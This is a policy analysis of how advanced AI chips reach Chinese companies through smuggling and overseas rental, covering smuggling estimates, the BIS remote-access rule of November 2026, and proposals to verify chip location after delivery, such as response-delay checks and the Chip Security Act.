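Epoch AI's resale estimate does not depend on a detection rate because it starts with resellers inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers advertise. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

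Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from sales per seller, which vary nearly sixtyfold, while the number of sellers varies fourfold. Epoch AI raises the upper limit for April to July 2025, when Washington was blocking the H20. The Financial Times reported that sellers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled AI chips in those months, nearly $400 million of it by one company. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and increases the total to cover the rest.

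The result is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The two methods agree closely, which is mildly reassuring, but they are not fully independent because five cases appear on both lists and some of the chips that dealers sold in 2025 may have come from Company-1.

Epoch AI combined the diversion and resale estimates by repeatedly drawing a possible value from each and averaging them, with more weight on diversion. Averaging narrows the range, since an extreme value from one estimate is usually averaged with an ordinary value from the other. The combined figure of 660,000 is closer to the resale estimate, despite the weighting, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging spreads the effect of that tail over more of the draws. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction,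 which is doubtful because both depend on what journalists could find.

### Earlier estimates

Grunewald and Fist made the first serious attempt to estimate how many chips get through, in a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that covers only 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, projected their figure into 2025. Epoch AI compares all three estimates.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2025 |
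|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | Uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's range for 2024 is much narrower than CNAS's, partly because the two treat sellers differently. CNAS drew one average sales figure and applied it to every seller, so an extreme draw made the whole market huge or tiny. Epoch AI lets sales differ between sellers but assumes that sellers share some of their good and bad years. Epoch AI also uses the diversion evidence, most of which became public after 2024.

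The two estimates are closer on the number of chips than on computing power. Epoch AI assumes that H100s and H200s made up about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024, while CNAS assumes 67 percent and a larger share of older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were B200s and B300s, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. The Super Micro indictment supports this assumption because it covers B200 servers.

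Agreement among the three estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its numbers of sellers and most of its sales figures for 2024 from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the other two estimates would share some of the error.

### What open records contain

C4ADS (2026) used actual records, so its evidence is firmer, but it documents a much smaller amount. It traced $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia chips that moved through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China in 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, less than the original price of one eight-chip H100 server. Company-1 allegedly sent 38 times the total value of those shipments to China in about three weeks.

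C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the real volume, since it counted only chips that the documents named. It would probably have missed Company-1's unmarked boxes. The three transit countries also do not include Thailand, Indonesia, Taiwan or Japan, all of which appear in other cases. The records may therefore mostly show traders who were careless or did not think they were doing anything wrong.

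Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers without the usual credentials supplied the chips as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. All 56 chips would fit in seven servers, too few for cargo inspection to stop reliably.

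### Detected and stopped

Epoch AI's detection rate measures how much smuggling becomes known, usually after the chips have arrived. Officers stop a far smaller share on the way. Malaysian and Taiwanese customs stopped 158 servers in their large cases of 2026. If each server held eight chips, they held 1,264 in total, less than half a percent of the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates reached China in 2025. At the low end of its range for that year, 110,000 chips, the share is about 1 percent. Unpublished seizures would raise the share, though probably not to the break-even rate.

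Sellers' compliance checks sometimes keep more servers out of China than border enforcement does. In a separate case, American prosecutors allege that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to buy servers for China by inventing customers in Thailand. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, of which 600 contained chips that needed a licence for China. According to Gerut, the order failed because of one company's compliance controls, and a later attempt to buy 500 more also failed. If the group had the money to complete the first purchase, the refusal kept nearly four times as many controlled servers out of China as the Malaysian and Taiwanese seizures combined.

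## Chinese companies renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use H100s without bringing them into China by renting time on them in a data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia and sending them work over a network. This is called remote access, and it works the same way as ordinary cloud computing. The chips stay where the supplier delivered them, so there is no shipment into China for customs officers to stop.

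### How the use of a chip crosses a border

The customer signs a contract with the data centre's operator and receives login details for the servers. Its engineers copy their program and training data to the operator's storage and start the training run from Shanghai. The run may last weeks while the engineers check on progress and send occasional instructions, so distance hardly matters. When it ends, they download the model's weights, the numbers that training has produced. They can then run the model in China on any suitable machine, including one with Chinese chips.

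Moving the training data is the hard part. A large video collection can easily reach a petabyte (a million gigabytes), which takes about three months to send over a line that carries one gigabit a second. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese company had avoided this delay by sending four engineers from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. They loaded the data onto about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips, trained a model, and took the results home. The company had rented the servers through a Malaysian firm with local directors.

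The engineers split the drives among four suitcases to avoid attracting attention at customs, but an officer who opened all four would have found only spreadsheets, pictures and video clips. The return trip was even less exposed to inspection, since a 500-gigabyte model takes little more than an hour to send over an internet connection that would need three months for a petabyte. BIS's November 2026 rule also removed the control-list entry for AI model weights, as Morrison Foerster notes.

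After the report, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken a domestic law. A month later, Zafrul Aziz said there was no evidence of chip smuggling, but this did not address the hard drives, because nobody had accused the engineers of moving chips. Malaysia does not seem to have published any finding about the rental itself, and it is hard to see which Malaysian law the rental could have broken.

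### How much computing they rent

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Operators do not publish the contracts that would confirm these projections.

If rented chips are a quarter of the combined total of chips in China and chips rented abroad, Chinese companies rent roughly a million H100-equivalents abroad. This rough estimate starts from Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which is about a third of China's computing power and so puts the total near 2 million at the end of 2025. Huawei should add 880,000 in 2026, for about 2.9 million, all assumed to be inside China. If the rented share is a fifth, the estimate falls to about 700,000, and if it is 30 percent,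 it rises to about 1.2 million. The estimate may be low because it leaves out chips that entered China during 2026, but it would be too high if Epoch AI's total already included some rented chips.

| Source of computing for Chinese companies | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| H200s that BIS approved for Chinese buyers | Nearly 880,000, many of them not delivered to the mainland |
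| Huawei's expected production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Chips rented abroad at the end of 2026 | Roughly 1 million, with a share of a quarter |

Rental is therefore probably as important as smuggling, and possibly more so. There is also enough data-centre capacity abroad for renting on a large scale. A million H100s would need nearly 1.3 gigawatts before cooling. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had in total at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies, either directly or through American cloud providers, and that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle and Google.

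The known contracts are much smaller than the estimate. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* describes the clearest one, which the Wall Street Journal uncovered. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia, in 32 racks worth about $100 million. The chips are equivalent to about 5,200 H100s, so it would take around 190 such deals to reach a million. If the Institute for Progress is right, a few very large customers must account for most of the rented computing. Telepolis also reports allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia.

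Outsiders cannot tell by testing a model whether its maker trained it on smuggled or rented chips, and a company can switch between the two. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are barred from export to China. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, the American government alleges that Moonshot used data centres in East Asia, and Moonshot reportedly sought access through Europe as well.

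### What BIS allowed before November 2026

For most of the past two decades, BIS did not regard renting out computing power as an export. It said so in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This was a sensible reading of a law about moving goods, and few people then expected a processor's location to matter much.

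The October 2023 rule made the distinction between buying and renting chips important. It required a seller to get a licence to send an advanced chip to any country if the chip was "for an entity" headquartered in China. ByteDance could not buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia without such a licence. But nearly everyone in the industry believed that a Malaysian company could buy the same H100s and rent them to ByteDance, because the rule did not mention computing services.

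On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed that the licence requirement for chip sales applied to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and that its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had not changed this. According to Quartz (2026), the guidance addressed whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to buy high-end processors. BIS also told bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop their existing work. Chinese companies could still rent chips from foreign owners.

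BIS now describes those years differently, arguing in the November rule that some rental was already illegal because a chip in a data centre that mainly serves Chinese companies was "for" those companies. National Law Review explains that this reading rests on a 2023 provision with a 50 percent test. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable, and Wiley says American controls did not previously bar such access. Operators who relied on BIS's opinions have reason to feel misled. A Malaysian official deciding whether to help enforce American rules may also wonder which of today's lawful deals BIS will later call violations.

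### The rule of 19 November

The November rule addressed the same activity through controls on hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls chips, so it required a licence for chips going to certain data centres and attached a condition to what happens there afterwards. BIS calls this a "logical extension" of the existing controls. Its press release says the text was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, wording that WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government about whether to issue the rule.

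A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre outside the United States provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the total processing performance of all the relevant chips.

| Hardware | Smallest number above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 758 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers |
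| Nvidia B200 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 223 chips |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 5 racks |
| AMD MI325X | 574 chips |

INF Tech's 32 racks would be almost seven times the threshold. The 300 servers in the hard-drive case would be about three times the threshold if each held eight H100s.

Whoever holds the chips, as well as the seller, may have to apply for a licence. Suppose an operator in Johor owns 2,000 H100s, bought lawfully in 2024, and rents 500 of them to a Chinese company, which is below the threshold. If the same customer rents 300 more, the operator exceeds the threshold and needs a licence, although no machine has moved. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer within the country, which it has power to license. The holder is responsible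 even if it took no part in the original sale. Sellers must now warn buyers about this, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Operators that already served Chinese companies in "significant volume" when the rule appeared get no exemption, though BIS did not define that term in this clause. They must have a licence by 17 February 2027 or face "future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, and Legal 500 points out that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator still waiting for an answer on that date. BIS has said only that it will review applications case by case. This is still a milder standard than the presumption of denial that BIS applies when a Chinese company's subsidiary tries to buy the same chips.

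BIS extended the rule to Chinese customers who get access through intermediaries. For example, a data centre may need a licence if its customer is a Singaporean software firm that uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company. A supplier must also find out how the operator checks its customers and who owns them. If the operator refuses to explain, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a restricted use. These checks would have had a fair chance of exposing the Malaysian firm in the hard-drive case, but only if someone had looked past its local directors to its owners.

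Several ways around the rule remain. One is for a Chinese company to rent up to 757 H100s from each of many unconnected operators. BIS adds up chips across "linked" data centres, which share work over a network, but not across unrelated ones. Reaching 30,000 chips this way would take 40 operators. Chips spread out like this would be nearly useless for training one large model, which requires them to exchange data constantly, but they would work well for running finished models for customers.

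The licence requirement also exempts chips that serve only "commercial recommender systems", which shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user. To qualify, the operator must send BIS certain information. ByteDance, whose main business depends on such systems, is an obvious candidate. The same chips can also train language models, so enforcing the exemption's limits depends on how well operators can monitor what their tenants run.

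The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported, so a Chinese company can still rent a thousand H100s in Texas.

BIS cannot enter a data centre in Johor to check any of this, so it relies on operators wanting to buy from American suppliers again. The threat of losing those suppliers is serious because AI chips go out of date in a few years, but it is weak against a company that expects to close. Governments also have an incentive to help. When BIS reviews licences for the five countries with a higher diversion risk, it will consider how effective each country's own export controls are and how well that country works with American enforcers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

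### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

A court could still decide that BIS has gone beyond its powers. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers, and for years BIS said that renting out computing power was none of these. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to change the law, apparently because it thought it needed the change to regulate such rentals.

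The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would add remote access to the activities BIS may regulate, license and punish. BIS could then control access directly, without having to present a change of customer as a transfer of goods. Since access does not depend on an export, BIS could probably also control remote use of chips in American data centres.

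The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Nvidia has been warning customers that the Act could expose them and Nvidia to legal action, and that it will not sell to anyone who rents more than half of its processors to Chinese companies. This limit is much looser than the November rule. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 40,000 to Chinese customers and satisfy Nvidia while exceeding BIS's threshold by a factor of more than 50. Nvidia's limit would mainly stop companies that exist to serve China.

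### Megaspeed: from renting to diversion

The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed is the hardest case to classify. It imported at least 136,000 chips, and Nvidia did not find about 50,000 of them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired a law firm to audit its inventory.

Chip diversion is easy to conceal in a rental business. A cloud company with Chinese tenants has a legitimate explanation for receiving money from China, placing large orders and moving servers between buildings, whereas a small trader who buys chips with money from China, as ALX Solutions allegedly did, looks suspicious.

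Renting can also turn into diversion gradually. An operator might begin by renting spare machines by the hour to anyone, including Chinese companies. Next it might rent whole racks to one Chinese customer for several years. In INF Tech's case, the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer, so the customer had in effect chosen the purchase. Finally, the operator might move those racks to a building in Shanghai. The customer would log in as before and might not notice. Only this last step moves chips into China, but by then the customer has had nearly everything an owner would have.

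Electricity records could show whether Megaspeed's uncounted chips are running elsewhere in Malaysia. In eight-chip servers, the chips would need at least 64 megawatts before cooling if they drew as much power as H100s. A Malaysian utility would know whether Megaspeed or its landlords were using that much more electricity than the counted chips require. If the chips were in storage instead, Megaspeed would be leaving about $1.5 billion of equipment idle while it lost value, based on the Super Micro case's average price of about $31,000 per chip, including the server. Operators do store chips while they wait for buildings to be finished, but that explanation becomes less plausible as the months pass.

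Prosecutors in the Super Micro case describe dummy servers, so the audit will be convincing only if it matches serial numbers to machines that are switched on. Malaysia may soon be able to check more for itself. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two would have revealed a gap like Megaspeed's much earlier.

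Washington's blacklisting of Megaspeed in November restricts new shipments to the company but does not recover the chips it already has. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month over his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reported soon afterwards that he might return.

### Should rental stay open?

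The best argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad is that their access can be monitored and cut off. The operator knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and the host government can inspect the data center. If relations with China worsen, the operator can close an account within minutes, but no one can recover a server already smuggled into China.

Rental probably also takes some customers away from smugglers. If ending it raised the resale price of chips in China from 1.5 to 2 times their cost, customs would have to seize half of shipments, rather than a third, to make smuggling unprofitable. Hosts and suppliers would also lose business, and governments that lose a profitable industry because of an American rule have less reason to help the United States by searching cargo.

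Renting out chips instead of selling them gives operators some view of how they are used and the power to cut off access, but these benefits are limited. Operators can usually see how many chips a customer is using but not what the customer is doing with them, and they have little reason to ask. Losing access matters a great deal to a company that runs its products on rented chips every day. It matters much less to a company training a model, which can download the finished weights and then lose nothing when the account closes. If the controls are meant to keep Chinese companies from training the strongest models, unrestricted rental defeats that purpose almost as completely as selling the chips.

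The argument for closing rental depends on how much of the rented computing power Chinese companies could replace. Smuggled chips and Chinese chips could each replace some of it, but both are in short supply. A million H100-equivalents is more than Huawei will make in 2026 and more than Epoch AI thinks were smuggled in up to 2025. Chinese companies could not replace that many quickly, so closing rental would almost certainly reduce their total computing power even if smuggling grew.

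A sensible policy would license rental for running models, with limits on how many linked chips one customer may have and regular reports from the operator, and refuse it for large training runs. BIS could do this through case-by-case review, but it has published no criteria for doing so, and 90 days is very little time for an agency that must first set them. If most applications are still waiting in February, honest operators will have to drop their Chinese customers, while operators that never applied keep serving theirs.

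### Data centres with chips from elsewhere

BIS's leverage over foreign data centres depends on their need for chips that fall under American law. An operator in a country that refuses to cooperate could try to buy chips that don't. JPMorgan estimates that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers has fallen to 39 percent, from more than 80 percent in 2023–2025, according to NDTV Profit. But much of the competition comes from other American designers, such as AMD and Google, whose chips BIS can control in the same way.

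The foreign direct product rule usually also covers chips designed by companies outside the United States. The November rule tightened this by giving factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is uncontrolled if its designer is in China or in one of the five countries with a higher diversion risk. A Malaysian designer could not easily have TSMC make AI chips for local data centres that rent to Chinese customers. Putting American chips in a foreign-made server does not avoid the controls either, because BIS no longer lets sellers rely on the small share of American content when they know of a restricted use.

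The remaining option is to rent Chinese-made chips abroad. If Huawei sold 50,000 chips to an Indonesian data centre that rented them to ByteDance, BIS would have little control over the arrangement. But while Huawei cannot meet demand at home, Chinese companies would be no better off, because those chips could have gone to a data centre in China instead. Such exports might still make sense for Beijing where electricity is cheaper or where it wants influence over a host government, but they would not increase the total number of chips available to Chinese companies.

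Chinese chips could weaken the controls indirectly. An operator that served its other customers on Huawei chips would depend less on American suppliers and could ignore BIS's threat of future restrictions. It could then keep renting its existing Nvidia chips to Chinese companies until they wore out. For now this would put the operator at a disadvantage, because Huawei makes so few chips. If Huawei's output grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic projection for 2030, a data centre in a country outside the coalition might be able to get all the chips it needs without an American licence. BIS would then have to persuade that country's government instead of the data centre's suppliers.

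## Checking where chips are after delivery

Customs officers can inspect a crate only while it passes through the airport, and some governments will not order inspections. Location verification checks after delivery that a chip is still where its licence says it should be, so it does not need those governments' officers. If a server leaves Malaysia through an airport where nobody opens crates, it will still be missing from the data centre that bought it. The check does depend on the buyer's cooperation, but most buyers have a reason to cooperate because they will want to order more chips.

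### Papers, visits and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare methods that the United States could start using within about a year. They rate how reliably each would expose three kinds of opponent: a state-backed organisation, a company buying through shell firms, and a broker set up to resell chips to banned customers. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement rather than on tests.

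| Method | What the checker does | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Follows a random sample of chips through invoices, air waybills and warehouse records | Low | Smugglers can forge papers, and the trail fades among foreign resellers |
| Site visit | Counts the machines and compares serial numbers with BIS's records | High | Visits cost a lot, and staff can stage the site |
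| Fixed cameras | Watches live video from the data centre | Medium | A smuggler could replace the feed with AI-generated video |
| Video walkthrough | Directs an employee with a camera from rack to rack | Medium | Staff can stage the scene, though unexpected instructions make that harder |
| Random return request | Picks a chip by serial number and has the owner send it to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours | High | Smugglers can move a serial number to another chip or send a replica |
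| Response delay | Times the chip's reply to a trusted server | High | It works only once the chip is installed and online |

A visit is useful only if the inspector knows what should be on the site. BIS's licence and export records show what sellers have shipped to a customer over the years, which may differ from what the customer holds today. Only a small class of pre-approved data centres must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Inspectors should also switch machines on, because dummy servers allegedly stood in for the real ones in the Supermicro case. They should check who is showing them round, because one defendant in that case allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

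Inspectors who visit only the sites a chip buyer has declared could miss chips held elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme partly because it relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities in the 1980s. It now draws on a much wider range of information about each country.

An inspector can ask a buyer to return randomly chosen chips instead of travelling to check them. If the buyer has sent a tenth of its chips to China, 22 requests have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of those chips. If it has sent half, five requests have a 97 percent chance. Honest owners would lose little, because they already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45 percent were replaced each year.

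Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are less impressed by returns. They judged each type of method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only site visits and response delay meet all four criteria, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of them. Their doubt about security seems justified, because a courier could fly a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur within 24 hours and post it to the embassy from there. But the smuggler would first have to find that chip in a customer's server and shut the server down, and repeat this for every later request. Returns would therefore work better against a buyer who has diverted thousands of chips than against one who has diverted a few.

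### Timing a chip's reply

The delay method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, judged it the most promising approach. The method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fool.

Each chip holds a secret key that should never leave it. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the signature back. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip maker's records to confirm that this particular chip replied.

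Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the exchange takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 200*t* km there and back, so the chip is within 100*t* km of the server. For a trusted server in Singapore, the shortest possible times are these:

| Location of the chip | Distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia | About 25 km | 0.25 ms |
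| Kuala Lumpur | About 300 km | 3 ms |
| Hainan, China's southernmost province | About 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Shenzhen | About 2,600 km | 26 ms |

Replies take longer than the distance alone requires, because cables bend and equipment along the route adds delay. The method therefore gives a maximum distance. A reply in 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 500 km of Singapore and so outside China. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a bad connection.

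A smuggler might put a relay computer in Johor to answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. The relay would receive the random number almost at once, but it could not produce the signature without the key. It would have to pass the number to Shenzhen and wait at least 26 milliseconds for the reply, so it could not make the chip respond any faster. It could not collect signatures in advance either, because the server picks a new number each time.

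Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could use a fast private cable to make a chip seem closer than it is. This would work against a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays, but not one that uses the physical limit. That limit needs a small margin because radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, which would cut the minimum reply time to about 17 milliseconds for Shenzhen and 13 for Hainan. If BIS required a reply within 10 milliseconds, no chip in a Chinese city could meet the deadline by any route, while a data centre in Kuala Lumpur would have up to 7 milliseconds to spare.

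Confirming that a chip is in Taiwan is harder because Taipei is only about 250 km from Fuzhou, on the Chinese coast. A signal makes that round trip in 2.5 milliseconds, and every millisecond the chip spends computing its signature adds 100 km to its possible distance from the server, so the trusted server would have to be very close to the data centre. A smuggler could also claim that chips are at a remote site where slow replies are normal. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend many servers near high-risk countries and a registry that ties each chip to a declared address.

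The method also assumes that nobody can extract the secret keys. If smugglers could copy the keys from a thousand chips, one ordinary computer in Johor could respond to location checks for all of them while the chips ran in Shenzhen. Each chip has its own key, so breaking open every chip would be expensive, but a flaw that exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips would make the checks unreliable. Fingerprinting might help because it identifies each device by small physical quirks instead of a stored key, and *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) applies it to location checks. The trusted servers need protection too, since anyone who controls one can falsify its measurements.

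The simplest way for a smuggler to evade location checks is to stop the chips from responding. BIS would then know that the chips were missing but not where they were. A large number of unresponsive chips would still be suspicious. If an operator explained them by reporting that 200 of its 2,000 chips had failed in a year, it would be claiming about 22 times the normal replacement rate.

A chip has no power or network connection during shipping and storage, so it cannot respond to location checks, and smugglers usually divert chips at this stage. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities secretly put tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted. Hiding trackers in every crate would be impractical, and smugglers who repack servers may find them.

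Sellers could limit diversion by waiting for one batch of chips to come online before shipping the next. Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the Supermicro case, allegedly received servers for about two years, but under such a rule it might have obtained only the first batch or two. But honest cloud companies whose buildings were not ready would also have to wait.

The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that it would cost under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Ansari estimates less than $1 million for setup and several years of maintenance. Both estimates draw on the IAPS paper, so they probably differ because they count different items. Even $12.5 million is about $2 for each AI chip that Nvidia will make in 2026. The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and site visits never found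 more diverted chips per dollar than this method did. They still want visits as a follow-up when chips stop replying.

### The Chip Security Act

No American law yet requires any of this. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June, would add the Act to the House's annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report on which mechanisms would work. Within a year of enactment, the department would have to require one for every AI chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

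Companies could meet the requirement in several ways:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- signed statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it still has all its chips
- response-delay checks with a trusted server
- any other method that Commerce accepts as showing with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a forbidden country

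The signed statements are the weakest option. They make sense for a large American cloud company that controls its own data centres and would lose far more than it gained by smuggling. How well they worked would depend largely on which other companies Commerce chose to trust.

The Act also lets Commerce verify the location of chips already abroad, keep a record of each chip's location and user, and require everyone in the supply chain to provide this information. Commerce may demand reports when a chip fails its check. The Act does not direct Commerce to require new hardware, a remote "kill switch" or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area, but it does not ban such requirements either, since it leaves Commerce's other powers untouched. Commerce could waive the Act's requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage and foreign chips without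 such checks were selling in large volumes.

In July the Act was due to go into the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. The administration had still not endorsed it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put it in the final bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act on chip sales to China and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. The three bills had changed little, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had yet to publish and pass the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the Act becomes law this month with its deadlines intact, the requirement should begin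 by about the end of 2027.

### Nvidia's change of course

Nvidia used to resist the idea. It said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

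Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him otherwise. He said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

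Nvidia's actions since then are better evidence. On 30 November, days before its chief executive testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the customer installs a program on its servers, which sends readings to a service that Nvidia runs. The tool can also check cryptographically that the hardware is genuine on Blackwell and newer chips, but not on the H100's generation.

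Nvidia, the largest supplier, has begun to impose a similar requirement on its own customers, so it is hard to call the idea infeasible, though it is still fair to call it "untested." Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, less than 2 percent of what Nvidia will make this year. Nvidia has not said when its requirement starts or exactly how it will check locations. It also has not shown that the requirement will bind customers who buy through server builders such as Super Micro, as Company-1 did.

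Others object that the Act would drive customers away. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares it with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He voted for that law and now blames it for encouraging foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. The precedent is worth taking seriously, but satellite buyers had other suppliers, whereas Huawei cannot yet meet demand even in China. The objection will be stronger if Chinese production grows a lot, and the Act's waiver seems designed for that possibility.

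Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking is not feasible at scale and that location means little without context, since a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or a middleman with ties to China. The feasibility point looks weaker now, and BIS only needs to know whether a chip has left the country where it should be. But the point about context is right, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Johor will pass every location check. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* puts such rentals at two-fifths of China's AI computing, well above the quarter that the Institute for Progress expects by the end of 2026.

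The Act's supporters make more modest claims for it than its critics suggest. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Location checks would show investigators where to look, but would not recover a chip or switch it off. Foster wants to go further next year with a bill requiring chips to confirm that they have a valid licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

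### BIS's capacity and private auditors

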